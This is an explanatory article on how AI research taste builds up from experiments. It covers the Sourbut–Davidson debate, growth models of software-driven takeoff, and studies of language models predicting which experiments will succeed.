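According to Sourbut, researchers use taste to come up with experiments, improve them and choose between them. They have to learn it from experiments, their own or other people's, because ordinary life doesn't teach anyone which tests of a new training method will be informative.

Taste therefore builds up like a stock of capital, at a rate that depends on experiment throughput and sample efficiency. A company that runs twice as many experiments adds lessons twice as fast, and so does one whose researchers learn twice as much from each result. On this account, an extra experiment may improve the company's software now, and it also helps the researchers choose better experiments later. The equations of the AI Futures Model include only the first effect.

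The stock also loses value. Suppose a researcher has tried forty ways of filtering training text on small models, and the strictest filters nearly always won. A small model trains on only a fraction of the available text, so discarding most of it still leaves enough, and the researcher learns to test strict filters first. The company then moves on to models large enough to need almost all the text. A strict filter now leaves so little that the model has to train on the same documents many times, and looser filters do better. The forty experiments were sound, but the habit they taught now leads the researcher to test the wrong filters first.

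Sourbut considers changes in data and model scale the most obvious causes of such losses in AI research. People also forget things or lose touch with their field, but in a fast-moving field they lose more because the frontier moves away from what they know. Without new experience, they would eventually have to go back to trial and error.

This kind of depreciation speeds up as research does. If a lesson about training methods now stays useful for two years and research speeds up tenfold, the lesson will last about ten weeks. AI systems would then need to learn ten times as fast just to keep the taste they had. That is no problem if the speedup came from running ten times as many experiments. But in AI 2027, the last tenfold speedup comes from better taste with no extra experiments, so the AI systems would have to learn ten times as much from each experiment.

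How quickly taste goes out of date depends on how well it generalizes. Sourbut distinguishes general habits of exploration, such as open-mindedness and planning for surprises, from a feel for a particular field. Researchers who change fields can still use the habits but mostly have to relearn the feel. *My research process*, a guide for researchers, partly supports this view. It warns that taste from other fields often translates poorly and can come with counterproductive habits. But it also treats good judgment as a fairly general skill, so improving at one part of research often helps with the others.

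Lifland, by contrast, called taste relatively independent of the domain. For a takeoff forecast, it may not matter much whether taste in AI research would transfer to chemistry. It matters more whether a few rounds of fast progress would change AI research so much that it amounted to another field.

### Three ways to get better taste

Sourbut argues that an AI system can choose better experiments only if it observes many more experiments, learns more from each one than people do, or deliberates at great length to make up for weak taste. Each is possible in principle, but Sourbut expects the returns to deliberation to run out quickly, because thinking longer about the same evidence helps less and less until new results arrive.

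One simple way to deliberate is to come up with many proposals and pick the one that looks best. If the value of the proposals follows a bell curve, the best of 10 is on average 1.5 standard deviations better than a typical proposal. This advantage rises to 2.5 standard deviations for the best of 100, 3.2 for the best of 1,000, and 3.9 for the best of 10,000. So each tenfold increase in thinking adds less than the one before.

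Those figures assume that the AI system always recognizes its best proposal, which would itself take excellent taste. If its estimates had a correlation of 0.3 with the proposals' real value, the proposal it rated highest out of 10,000 would be just 1.2 standard deviations better than a typical one, and a perfect judge choosing from ten proposals would do better.

Sourbut acknowledges that real deliberation should work better than this, because a researcher can refine and combine earlier ideas instead of starting over each time. But refinement also depends on taste. *Reinforcement learning agency and taste*, which also describes taste as a learned evaluator, says that exploration ideally strengthens the evaluator faster than its errors compound. An AI system with weak taste might therefore spend a long time developing an idea in the wrong direction.

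In the extreme case, thought could replace experiments altogether. Davidson mentions that an unlimited number of AI researchers could simulate an experiment by working through a neural network's calculations in their heads, using no other computing power. Davidson admits that this isn't feasible. The example shows only that deliberation has no strict limit in principle, and it is of little help in estimating how far thought could replace experiments at a real company.

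Better sample efficiency is more promising, since it would let taste grow quickly from few results, but AI systems might not be able to invent it. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, podcast host Dwarkesh Patel calls it "super implausible" that automated researchers would solve efficient learning from experience while lacking the basic learning abilities of a child.

Patel's objection is weaker than it sounds, because people often build machines that can do what they cannot. The best chess engines, for example, would beat their own programmers every time. But the objection does apply to the start of a takeoff, when AI systems would have to do the research with whatever learning ability they already had.

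Sourbut also suspects that research will improve sample efficiency at a different rate from effective compute, partly because gains in effective compute are easier to verify. One training run can show that a method saves compute. To show that a method helps AI systems acquire taste faster, a company would have to let them observe a series of experiments, choose new ones and wait for the results.

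### A starting stock without a flow

AI systems can start with some research taste from the textbooks and papers they were trained on, and a company could also train them on its research logs or on interviews with its best researchers. Sourbut agrees that this would give them a useful start, and perhaps take them somewhat past the current frontier.

But written records leave out much of what researchers know. People usually learn more from doing research than from reading about it, and much of a company's experience is tacit and spread across many people. An AI system trained on the logs would be competing with everything the whole staff had learned, including what nobody wrote down.

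Old records also can't contain the results of new experiments. A company that interviewed all its researchers in 2026 would capture what they had learned by then, and those lessons would lose value as its methods changed. Sourbut therefore sees textbooks and interviews as a one-time addition to the stock. How long that addition would last depends on how fast the stock depreciates, which Sourbut doesn't claim to know.

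### Pooling the experience of every copy

Davidson's post is mainly about a different worry, that a fixed supply of chips would keep AI progress from accelerating. It gives a 10–40% chance that effective compute would rise at least 100,000-fold in under a year without more hardware. In a comment, Sourbut objected that gaining skills takes experience, and experience takes interaction with the world. Sourbut argued that AI systems might become extremely fast and very good at learning, yet start out no better than the best human experts in fields with plenty of data and no better than the best human novices elsewhere.

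Davidson agreed that AI systems would be weakest where they had the least experience. But he argued that to speed up AI research they need experience only of AI research, which they would generate in parallel across every part of the work. Sourbut replied that they would still lack a feel for what is new and interesting in any field where data are hard to get. Davidson then predicted that AI systems could gather more data in under a year than a human expert sees in a lifetime, so he didn't expect big delays.

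Sourbut accepted the prediction about the amount of data but doubted that enough of it would come from contact with experiments at the frontier, and suggested that this might be the crux. Davidson answered that people also get only a small part of their experience at the frontier. If it takes 1,000 experiments to advance the frontier by one step, a human expert might experience 10 of them, whereas an AI system that learns from all its copies would experience all 1,000.

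This is a good answer, and it is stronger because research taste depreciates. At 10 experiments per step, a human expert would need a hundred steps to see as many experiments as the AI system sees in one. By then, most of the early lessons would be out of date. A long career therefore can't make up for seeing only a few frontier experiments at a time.

Sourbut responded that people also learn from their colleagues. Some of each lesson is lost in the process, but within one company the transfer is probably quite high. That could shrink the AI system's advantage considerably. If a tenth of what each experiment teaches reaches the colleagues who didn't take part, a human expert gets 109 experiments' worth of lessons per step instead of 10, and the advantage falls from a hundredfold to about ninefold. If half reaches them, the expert gets 505 experiments' worth, and the advantage falls to about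 twofold.

Pooling also has a limit that neither of them mentioned. Once an AI system has learned from all 1,000 experiments, its taste can keep growing only if the company runs more experiments or the system learns more from each. Davidson's argument is therefore a strong reason to expect AI systems to overtake human researchers, but a weaker reason to expect their taste to keep improving as quickly afterwards, which the fastest forecasts also require.

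Researchers learn less from 1,000 experiments run at the same time than from 1,000 run one after another. As Sourbut has pointed out, they can't use the lessons of one experiment to design another that is already running. A large company that wanted its AI systems to learn as much as possible from its chips would have to balance the number of experiments it ran at once against the number of rounds.

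By the end of the exchange, Sourbut thought the two had "basically the same model" with slightly different parameters. Sourbut was unsure whether it would be bold to expect AI systems to exceed humanity's best taste within a year in most fields, but thought it might be possible where much of the work can be done on computers, perhaps including software. AI research is mostly done on computers, so it is one of the more favorable cases for Davidson's argument.

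### Learning from deployed agents

Kokotajlo's idea of learning from a fleet of deployed agents broadens the same argument. In Davidson's example, an AI system that needed a hundred times as many experiments as a person to learn the same lesson would learn as much from the 1,000 pooled experiments as a person learns from 10. A fleet with still more experience could put the AI system ahead of the person despite its poor data efficiency.

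Deployed AI agents get little of the experience that would build research taste. Most write programs and documents for customers, and few see how a new training method behaves on a large model. AI companies also may not be free to use what these agents see. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) notes that the most successful sales pitch to businesses is currently a promise never to train on their data. The agents doing research inside the AI company have the most relevant experience, but chips limit the number of experiments they can run.

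A company also needs a way to pass what one copy learns to all the others. Continual learning, in which an AI system keeps learning while it works, would make this much easier. In a discussion on the AI Futures Project's blog, Kokotajlo guessed that continual learning might be mostly solved by January 2029 or 2030, shortly before AI reaches human level overall. Some Anthropic employees expected a satisfactory solution in 2026. If Kokotajlo is right, pooled experience would become much more useful around the time a takeoff would need it.

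### Which experiments teach anything about the frontier

Experience may grow even when the supply of chips is fixed. Davidson points out that when algorithms become twice as efficient, a company can run twice as many experiments on models of the same capability with the same chips. AI systems could then learn from a growing number of results throughout a takeoff, and their taste might improve quickly.

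That works only if experiments on relatively small models keep teaching useful lessons, and in the filtering example they did not. Davidson considers whether only "near-frontier" experiments matter, meaning those that use around 1% as much compute as the company's biggest training run. A company with ten times the compute of its biggest run could do 1,000 of them. Better software would make each experiment more informative about capable models, but it would not raise the number of near-frontier experiments, because they are defined by their share of compute.

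Davidson doubts that near-frontier experiments are essential. Over the past decade, the biggest training runs have grown faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the world can now run fewer near-frontier experiments. If these experiments were a bottleneck, algorithmic progress should have slowed, but it did not.

One commenter replied that a single company could have kept its number of experiments steady. Whether a company spends $1 million or $100 million on a model, it can run 500 experiments, each a thousandth the size of the main run, with half the compute of that run. Davidson had the impression, but wasn't confident, that OpenAI's biggest runs used far less than 10% of its compute in 2015 and had used a larger share since.

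The historical record is some evidence that small experiments are enough to find better algorithms, but it is weaker evidence that they are enough to build taste. The number of researchers also grew much larger over the same period, and learning from one another's published results may have made up for having fewer large experiments. In a takeoff with a fixed supply of chips, AI systems would already be learning from all of their company's experiments, so they could not get the same benefit again.

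### Leaving the human record behind

Forethought's paper predicts something close to Sourbut's depreciation, although it argues for the opposite conclusion. The problem begins when a company could make about as much research progress with only its AI systems as with only its human researchers. The AI systems would outnumber the researchers and think faster, but they would probably still need much more data than humans to learn something new. They would have matched the researchers by training on millions of human-written posts, tutorials and programs about today's methods.

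As the AI systems invented new methods, that material would become less useful. The systems might even fall back below the level of human researchers, because nobody would have written a comparable body of work about the new methods. Forethought calls this loss a paradigm tax. It could affect the systems' general understanding of the new methods as well as their choice of experiments.

To remedy this, the AI systems could write up each discovery and train their successors on the reports. But a few papers would not be enough for systems that learn so inefficiently, so the AI systems would have to produce a large and varied set of examples, which takes compute. Training only on data from AI systems also often works less well than training on data that includes some from humans. Forethought thinks that companies can overcome these problems with better training methods, better artificial data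 or longer learning within a task, but that doing so will slow progress.

It predicts that progress will still accelerate despite the tax. Every new paradigm would arrive without a large body of writing about it, so each step would become harder by roughly the same proportion. Suppose three successive steps would take 12, 6 and 3 months without the tax. If the tax adds 50% to each, they take 18, 9 and 4.5 months, and each step still takes half as long as the last.

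The argument works if the tax is a constant share of each step. But suppose AI systems need a fixed number of experiments to get a feel for each new paradigm, and running them occupies the company's chips for three months. The same steps would then take 15, 9 and 6 months, and no later step could take less than three. Progress would accelerate at first and then level off, unless the AI systems learned to manage with fewer experiments or the company got more chips.

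If mastering a new paradigm mostly means writing millions of worked examples, AI systems can do that faster as they improve, and Forethought is probably right. But worked examples can teach only what is already known about a method. If the AI systems also have to find out which experiments with it are worth running, they need results, and how fast they learn depends on experimental throughput and sample efficiency, as Sourbut says.

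### The quantities in dispute

Sourbut, Davidson and Forethought all accept that a shortage of relevant experience would slow AI research to some degree. Forethought would be surprised if the data bottlenecks it examined made a software-driven takeoff take more than twice as long. Sourbut has not offered a comparable estimate, and the exchange with Davidson leaves room for anything from a minor delay to a much slower takeoff. The answer depends mainly on four quantities:

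- how much progress it takes for half of today's lessons to become useless
- how fast sample efficiency improves as AI systems become more capable
- how well lessons from small experiments hold for the largest models
- how much of what one human researcher learns reaches the others

The last of these affects how much better AI systems' taste would be than people's when the systems first pooled their experience. The other three determine whether that taste would keep improving afterward, so they matter more for whether a takeoff accelerates.

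Taste could come entirely from experience and still grow much as the AI Futures Model assumes. This would happen if sample efficiency rose fast enough with effective compute to make up for the limited number of experimental results and for lessons going out of date.

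## Projected acceleration when taste depends on experience

If research taste comes from experience, better taste alone can speed up AI progress only if AI systems learn more and more from each experiment. The calculation below is this reference's own illustration, not a published forecast. It keeps the AI Futures Model's software equation and changes only what taste depends on.

As in a taste-only singularity, AI systems do all the research, and training compute and throughput stay fixed:

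dS/dt = S^(1−β) × T × X

Dividing both sides by S shows that the growth rate of software efficiency is proportional to T / S^β. Progress therefore accelerates only if taste rises faster than S^β. With β at 0.315, Lifland's December 2025 median, taste has to rise by more than 24% each time software efficiency doubles.

### Two sources of taste in the same equation

If taste is capability-driven, T = S^m, and the growth rate is proportional to S^(m−β). At the median m of 0.248, taste rises by 19% per doubling of software efficiency. That is less than 24%, so each doubling takes about 5% longer than the last. (The 20% figure in the December model refers to doublings of research speed, each of which takes about four doublings of software efficiency.)

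If taste is experience-driven, it depends on the experience stock K instead:

T = K^a, with dK/dt = X

The exponent a is the number of doublings of taste per doubling of experience. (This exponent was b in the earlier formula that split the measured taste slope into two causes.) If a is 0.5, an AI system that has learned from twice as many experiments has 41% more taste. The power-law form is a guess borrowed from Wright's law, under which each doubling of total units produced cuts the cost of the next unit by a constant percentage. Sourbut's essay *You can't skip exploration* cites that law as a very general pattern in industrial learning.

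The growth rate follows in four steps, leaving out constants that only set the units:

1. Dividing dS/dt by dK/dt cancels X and leaves dS/dK = S^(1−β) × K^a.
2. Integrating gives S^β / β = K^(1+a) / (1+a), plus a constant that depends on the starting point.
3. After enough progress the constant hardly matters, so K is proportional to S^(β/(1+a)), and taste to S^(aβ/(1+a)).
4. Dividing taste by S^β gives a growth rate proportional to S^(−β/(1+a)).

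The last exponent is negative no matter how large a is, so growth always slows. When a is 0.5, the exponent is −0.21, and each doubling of software efficiency takes about 16% longer than the one before.

This is because a fixed supply of chips adds the same number of lessons every month. The stock of lessons doubles after a year, then after two more, then after four more. Taste keeps improving, but by a smaller percentage each year, and software efficiency eventually grows as a power of time, t^((1+a)/β). The exponent here is roughly five, so efficiency rises steeply, but its percentage growth rate halves whenever the elapsed time doubles.

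Experience still helps, because each doubling takes 16% longer than the last, while it would take 24% longer if taste never improved. But when taste comes from capability, each doubling takes only 5% longer. If the first doubling takes six months, the tenth takes about nine months with capability-driven taste and 22 months with experience-driven taste.

### How much better at learning AI systems must become

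So far, an AI system learns the same amount from an experiment however good its software is. Suppose instead that sample efficiency rises as S^q:

dK/dt = S^q × X

The same four steps now give:

growth rate of S ∝ S^((aq − β)/(1 + a))

Growth accelerates only if aq is greater than β. If a is 0.5, q must be above 0.63, which means each doubling of software efficiency must make AI systems learn at least 55% more from every experiment. Each doubling would take 8% longer than the last if q were 0.3, and 8% less time if q were 1.

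| a | Extra taste from twice the experience | Lengthening of each software doubling at q = 0 | q needed for acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 24% | impossible |
| 0.2 | 15% | 20% | 1.58 |
| 0.5 | 41% | 16% | 0.63 |
| 1 | 100% | 12% | 0.32 |

The product aq replaces m. A forecaster who believes that taste comes from experience can therefore still accept the AI Futures Model's conclusion about whether progress accelerates, if learning improves fast enough. The changes in pace are gentler, though, because of the division by 1 + a. When progress slows, the company runs more experiments per doubling of software efficiency, which gives its AI systems more to learn from, and when progress speeds up, it runs fewer.

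Part of q could come from experiments that need less compute, rather than from better learning. Davidson observes that better algorithms let a company run more experiments on models of the same capability. If those experiments stay as informative, the number of useful results doubles with each doubling of S, which adds 1 to q. That would be enough for acceleration at a = 0.5, but not at a = 0.2. If researchers can learn only from experiments close to the size of the biggest models, the extra experiments add nothing to q, and all of q has to come from better learning.

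Forethought expects large gains in learning during a software-driven takeoff. It lists several routes, including better training algorithms, learning within a task, and synthetic data, and cites humans as proof that much higher sample efficiency is possible. But it says it is unclear how much the sample efficiency of training language models has increased so far. Even if learning can improve a lot, q could still be low, because it measures how fast learning improves relative to the rest of the software.

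Some published projections would require a very high q. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) models a case of full automation in which the growth rate of software quality is proportional to that quality raised to the power 0.39. Each doubling takes 76% as long as the last, and the growth rate rises more than tenfold in about a year and a half. Experience-driven taste would produce the same exponent only if q were 1.8, given β = 0.315 and a = 0.5. Each doubling of software efficiency would then let AI systems learn about three and a half times as much from each experiment.

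### Lessons that go out of date

Sourbut's account also has the stock losing value as the frontier moves. If the loss is proportional to the growth of software, the equation becomes:

dK/dt = S^q × X − δ × K × (growth rate of S)

With δ at 1, old lessons lose half their value each time software efficiency doubles. The long-run solution is:

K^(1+a) = (1 + a) / (β + q + δ(1 + a)) × S^(β+q)

Depreciation appears only in the fraction in front. A higher δ lowers the stock at every level of software but doesn't change the power of S or the threshold. At a = 0.5 and q = 0, a δ of 1 makes taste 44% lower than without depreciation. Each doubling then takes about 1.8 times as long, but is still 16% longer than the one before.

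A growth model in *Knowledge Accumulation, Privacy, and Growth in a Data Economy* (2021) behaves similarly. In its basic version, data become worthless after each period. Long-run growth is much the same if data instead accumulate and depreciate gradually.

This supports Forethought's argument that outdated data would slow a takeoff without stopping its acceleration. But Forethought starts from a takeoff that would otherwise accelerate, which requires aq to exceed β when taste comes from experience.

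The result would change if each doubling of software made old lessons obsolete faster than the previous doubling had. If δ rose as a power of S, the exponent would have to be subtracted from q. Sample efficiency could then improve greatly without causing acceleration, because the AI systems would need the improvement just to keep up with changes in their field.

### The jump from pooling

In Davidson's example, an AI system that learns from all its copies has a hundred times as much experience as a human expert. That multiplies taste by 100^a, which is 10 if a is 0.5 and 2.5 if a is 0.2.

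An AI system that started with median taste would pass the best human, whose taste is 3.7 times the median, in one jump if a were 0.5, but not if a were 0.2. If a tenth of each lesson already reaches a person's colleagues, the AI's advantage in experience is only about ninefold, and its taste triples at a = 0.5.

Pooling happens only once, and growth afterward follows the same equation as before. The table below shows a company whose software efficiency is doubling once a year at the start. In the two pooling cases, AI systems gain a hundredfold advantage in experience at the start and learn from all later experiments. Throughput is fixed, q is 0 and lessons don't depreciate.

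| Source of taste | Doublings in year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability, m = 0.248 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 4.5 |
| Experience, a = 0.5, no pooling | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 3.8 |
| Experience, a = 0.2, pooling | 2.0 | 1.4 | 1.1 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 6.3 |
| Experience, a = 0.5, pooling | 5.4 | 2.5 | 1.7 | 1.3 | 1.1 | 12.0 |

With a at 0.5, software initially improves ten times as fast as before pooling. But the stock is so large that new experiments increase it by only a small percentage. Each of the early doublings takes about 23% longer than the one before, almost as if taste had stopped improving. By the fifth year, the company is back to about one doubling a year.

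The experience-driven case has still improved software about 4,000-fold, compared with 23-fold in the capability-driven case. Experience-driven taste could therefore produce a very fast start to takeoff, and someone watching the first year might reasonably think that progress had become self-accelerating. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026), a software intelligence explosion requires the growth rate to keep rising as AI improves, with compute and human labor fixed, so a temporary rise does not count.

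After the jump, taste improves much less than software. If the AI systems began with a median researcher's taste, they would have 10 times that after pooling and 13 times after five years. The AI Futures Model places a superintelligent AI researcher at about 50 times the median. Pooling could therefore take AI systems well past the best humans but leave them far short of that milestone.

### Adding chips

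Real companies keep buying chips, which makes the outlook better under either assumption. If throughput doubles at a steady pace, software efficiency eventually grows at a steady pace too, even where it would slow down with fixed chips. The number of software doublings for each doubling of throughput is then:

- capability-driven taste: 1 / (β − m)
- experience-driven taste: (1 + a) / (β − aq)

These formulas apply when growth would otherwise slow. If taste never improved, each doubling of throughput would support 3.2 doublings of software efficiency. Experience-driven taste with a = 0.5 raises this to 4.8, because an extra experiment improves the software now and helps researchers choose better experiments later. With q = 0.3, the figure rises to 9.1.

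Capability-driven taste gives about 15 at the median m of 0.248, but this result is sensitive to m because m is so close to β. Lowering m to 0.2 cuts it to under 9. A company would approach any of these rates only after its throughput had grown severalfold, and that growth could take longer than the whole takeoff.

Chips also allow larger training runs, but when taste comes from experience, these runs improve the choice of experiments only if the larger system learns more from the same results. A company that believed taste came from experience would therefore have more reason to choose thousands of experiments over one huge training run.

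### Taste from both

The simplest way to combine the two assumptions is to multiply them:

T = S^m × K^a

The growth rate is then proportional to S^((m + aq − β)/(1 + a)), and progress accelerates if m + aq is greater than β. Capability now both improves an AI system's choices directly and helps the system learn more from each result.

Here m must include only the direct effect, but the published 0.248 may also include some of the effect of experience. At a = 0.5, q has to be above 0.38 if half of the published value is direct, while 0.13 is enough if all of it is. In that case, even a modest improvement in learning could raise q enough.

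Multiplying the two ingredients may be wrong, because it assumes that plenty of one can make up for a shortage of the other. An AI system with excellent general reasoning might be unable to choose well in a field where nobody has run the relevant experiments, and one with access to millions of results might not understand them. If taste instead equals the smaller of S^m and K^a, progress accelerates only if both m and aq exceed β. When m and aq are both 0.2, progress accelerates if the ingredients multiply but slows if the scarcer one limits taste.

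Tadepalli reaches a similar two-part condition for AI research as a whole. In the model, AI systems have to become able to do more research tasks and get more done per unit of compute. The slower of these two improvements determines whether progress accelerates. Tadepalli finds an explosion in 49% of simulations, but the model has no stock of experience and deliberately excludes experiment compute. Tadepalli is testing whether AI labor can replace human labor, not whether either would have enough results to learn from.

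### Published models with accumulating data

The closest published model, *Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026), covers the whole economy. In it, data accumulate as a by-product of production. Data from a task make capital, which includes AI systems, more productive at that task, with diminishing returns. In some versions, the data also help with other tasks. As capital becomes more productive, it takes over more tasks, which affects what data the economy generates next.

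With a fixed amount of capital, automation can be rapid at first but always slows in the long run. The share of tasks that people do shrinks only as a power of time. When the economy can also invest in more capital, the same feedback loop produces explosive growth, even if extra data bring steeply diminishing returns. Much as with fixed capital, progress in the illustration above slows because the amount of work done limits learning by doing.

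Farboodi and colleagues' model differs in two important ways. They assume that data never depreciate, which is reasonable for recordings of office work but less so for lessons about training methods. Their model also has no counterpart to q, because the AI systems don't invent better ways to learn. It therefore supports the prediction of a slowdown when resources are fixed, but can't show whether better learning would overcome it.

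*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff et al., 2026) includes a stock of data in a model of AI research. Data raise AI capabilities, and economic growth pays for more data. The paper mentions taste only as an example of something people might still have to supply, but it also describes a general test for systems with several accumulating stocks, which can be used to check the threshold above.

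The test uses a table of elasticities, each of which gives the percentage change in how fast one stock accumulates when another stock rises by 1%. For the mixed case, the entries are:

| | Effect of 1% more S | Effect of 1% more K |
|---|---|---|
| On dS/dt | 1 − β + m | a |
| On dK/dt | q | 0 |

Progress accelerates if the largest eigenvalue of this matrix, which measures the combined strength of its feedback loops, is above 1. The eigenvalues λ satisfy λ² − (1 − β + m)λ − aq = 0, and the larger one exceeds 1 exactly when m + aq > β. If taste comes only from experience, m is zero and the condition becomes aq > β.

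Cunningham and colleagues also calculate that a one-point gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index would have to raise research productivity by at least 15% for progress to sustain its own acceleration. They roughly estimate that each point has raised productivity by 9% since the launch of coding agents, though this effect has been growing. If some of that 9% came from AI systems learning from a growing number of experiments, the effect would be smaller at a company whose stock of chips had stopped growing.

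### Where the illustration could mislead

Nobody has measured a or q, and the values used here are only examples. If experience alone explained the spread of taste among people, the spread would give a rough sense of a. For the best researcher to be 3.7 times as good as the median one, they would need about 14 times as much relevant experience if a were 0.5, which is conceivable, but about 700 times as much if a were 0.2, which is not. But some people surely learn more from each experiment than others, so the spread is weak evidence about a.

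The value of β may also be too low for this purpose. Cunningham and colleagues show how to estimate the difficulty of research by comparing past growth in software efficiency with growth in research inputs. If human researchers' taste was also improving with experience then, some of the progress came from that improvement, and the method underestimates how hard research was. An estimate of 0.315 would correspond to a true β of about 0.47 at a = 0.5. With q at 0, growth would then slow by 24% per doubling instead of 16%, and acceleration would require a considerably higher q, above 0.95.

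The equations also treat learning as immediate. But learning from an experiment has to wait for its result, and this delay limits growth just as the wait for a new training run does. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, calls the time for one pass through the feedback loop the "generation time" and shows that growth can't become infinite at a finite date unless this time rapidly approaches zero. If aq exceeded β, progress could still accelerate for a while.

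Power laws are convenient, but real learning may not follow them. Experience might matter a lot for the first thousand experiments and hardly at all after the first million, in which case *a* would fall over time. AI systems might also make a single breakthrough in sample efficiency, which would raise *K* quickly without producing a steady *q*. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* similarly argues that the wider debate relies on weak data and misspecified models.

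Finally, this model treats taste as a single number, so enough poorly chosen experiments can always replace a few excellent ones. Tadepalli objects to the same feature in standard growth models, which imply that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Experience may also build some parts of taste faster than others. An AI system can learn which settings to try next from thousands of small training runs, but it can learn which research programs deserve a year's work only when such programs end. The second kind of taste could then have a much lower q than the first, and progress would slow once the company had exhausted the improvements that quick experiments could find.

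## Evidence on whether experience improves the choice of experiments

Several recent studies have compared the same AI model with and without the results of past experiments, so a difference in capability cannot explain their findings. Past results clearly help a model predict which experiments will work, but they have helped much less when an AI agent carries out a whole project. None of the studies gives a usable value for the return to experience (the exponent a in the illustration above), but together they narrow the possibilities.

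### Predicting results from past results

Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, collected pairs of competing ideas from conference papers, such as two ways of getting a chatbot to ignore its safety training. They trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 6,000 pairs to predict which idea had done better on most of the paper's benchmarks, and gave it a tool for finding older papers. Each of the 1,585 test pairs included at least one idea published after GPT-4.1's original training data ended in June 2024.

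GPT-4.1 picked the winner 51.9% of the time without the extra training, even with the search tool. Training on past pairs raised this to 77%. Wen and colleagues asked each question twice, with the ideas in both orders, and counted inconsistent answers as wrong, so guessing at random each time would have scored 25%. Some of the increase may therefore reflect more consistent answers instead of better judgment.

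For comparison with the system, 25 researchers in natural language processing judged 45 pairs, with five researchers on each pair. Their majority vote was right 48.9% of the time and the system was right 64.4% of the time, a difference of seven pairs. The best researcher on each topic, chosen after the results were known, reached 60%. The researchers spent about nine minutes on a pair, much less than they would spend before committing to a project.

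Published ideas are a filtered sample, so Wen and colleagues also tested the system on 33 pairs from unpublished projects, each of which had taken a researcher about 100 hours to carry out. The system got 63.6% right. Random guessing would do at least that well about one time in twelve. Each pair compared a new idea with an existing baseline, so a system that had only learned how often new ideas fail might have done better than chance.

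The study is good evidence that a model can learn from other people's experiments which ideas tend to work. It is harder to say how much of this GPT-4.1 learned from the 6,000 pairs and how much was knowledge from pretraining that fine-tuning drew out. In a follow-up, *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan, 2026), small models trained on past comparisons matched or outperformed frontier models. Experience can therefore make up for a good deal of general capability on this task.

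### Choosing what to run next

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, came closer to measuring taste. They gave Anthropic's Opus 5 descriptions of proposed changes to an AI system and had it predict how much each would help. Opus 5 made the predictions once without the results of earlier experiments on the same system and once with them. All the experiments behind the study took about 172,000 hours on H100 chips.

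The table shows how well Opus 5's ranking of the proposals matched the measured ranking, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 means no relationship.

| System being improved | Past experiments supplied | Without records | With records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small language model (OLMo3-100M) | 320 | 0.62 | 0.90 |
| Diffusion language model | 536 | 0.46 | 0.78 |
| Math training | 180 | 0.43 | 0.70 |
| Reinforcement learning for coding | 34 | 0.48 | 0.62 |
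| Inference speed | 457 | 0.54 | 0.88 |

The smallest improvement came with the fewest records, and the other four improvements were fairly similar. Diminishing returns would produce this pattern, but the five systems differ in too many other ways to fit a curve.

Better predictions also led to better choices. When Opus 5 picked three of sixteen proposals, the gain it lost by missing the best one was 58% smaller on average if it had records. A longer test on the small language model ran for eight rounds, and in each round Opus 5 picked three of sixteen new proposals. It saw the results of its earlier picks whether or not it started with records. When it started with 244 records from the same system, the best improvement it had found by the end was 15.8% larger.

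That 15.8% can't be turned into a value for a, because a model without records still knows about many published experiments from its training, and nobody knows how large that initial stock is. Suppose the figure means 15.8% more taste. If the initial stock was equivalent to about 720 of the study's records, the extra 244 increased it by a third, and a is 0.5. If it was equivalent to only 73, the extra records more than quadrupled it, and a is 0.1.

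Producing the 244 records that supplied this experience also took about ten times as much computing as the 24 experiments they helped to choose, since an experiment on this system used about 18 chip-hours on average. An AI company would already have such records from its earlier research and could use them many times, but producing new ones would still take up its chips.

Wang and colleagues supplied the proposals, so their study covers only the selection of experiments, not whether experience helps a model think of better ones. *Experimental Experience Modeling for Autonomous Research* (2026) goes further with an agent that keeps a library of lessons from its experiments and consults it before pursuing a new direction. The library improved the agent's research performance on benchmarks.

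### Agents that run their own experiments

*From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (Qin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents learn from one research project to the next. Five agents worked through series of three to five related machine-learning problems, with 30 minutes per problem. One copy of each agent kept its files, code and conversation history throughout, while another started afresh on every problem.

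The agents with memory found good solutions sooner, but most did not end up with better ones. The table shows the advantage from memory on a 100-point scale. The search score is higher when an agent finds good solutions early.

| Agent | Gain in search score | Gain in final result |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | +21.3 | +0.4 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | +20.9 | +7.6 |
| Opus 5 | +7.5 | −0.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +6.1 | −0.8 |
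| GPT-5.4 | +3.0 | +0.2 |

Much of the early lead came from getting a working solution sooner. With memory, Kimi K3 produced its first valid solution 9.2 minutes earlier, a saving of nearly a third of the time available. When Qin and colleagues adjusted for this head start and for the quality of the first solution, memory no longer helped any of the five agents. The agents mostly carried over working code and a decent starting point, which in this report's terms raises experiment throughput more than research taste.

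A second experiment, on energy forecasting, tested the lessons separately from everything else in memory. Each agent started with no memory of earlier problems and was given written summaries from earlier problems in the same series, summaries from an unrelated series, or no summaries. Relevant summaries gave three of the four models a better first solution than irrelevant ones did, but then slowed their search. The fourth model, Sonnet 4.6, showed the opposite pattern. For two of the models, irrelevant summaries improved the final result about as much as relevant ones did.

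This seems to contradict Wang and colleagues, but the two studies differ in how many experiments an agent could run. An agent that can run many quick tests in half an hour gains little from choosing them well, since it can try the next idea if one fails. In Wang and colleagues' study, Opus 5 could pick only three options out of sixteen. Qin and colleagues also found, on one series of problems, that memory improved GPT-5.6 Sol's final results less as they extended the time limit from 15 minutes to an hour. In a takeoff, experiments would be scarce relative to ideas, so Wang and colleagues' study is the better guide. Qin and colleagues' agents also had only a few short projects to learn from, and all but one agent had only a single run of each kind.

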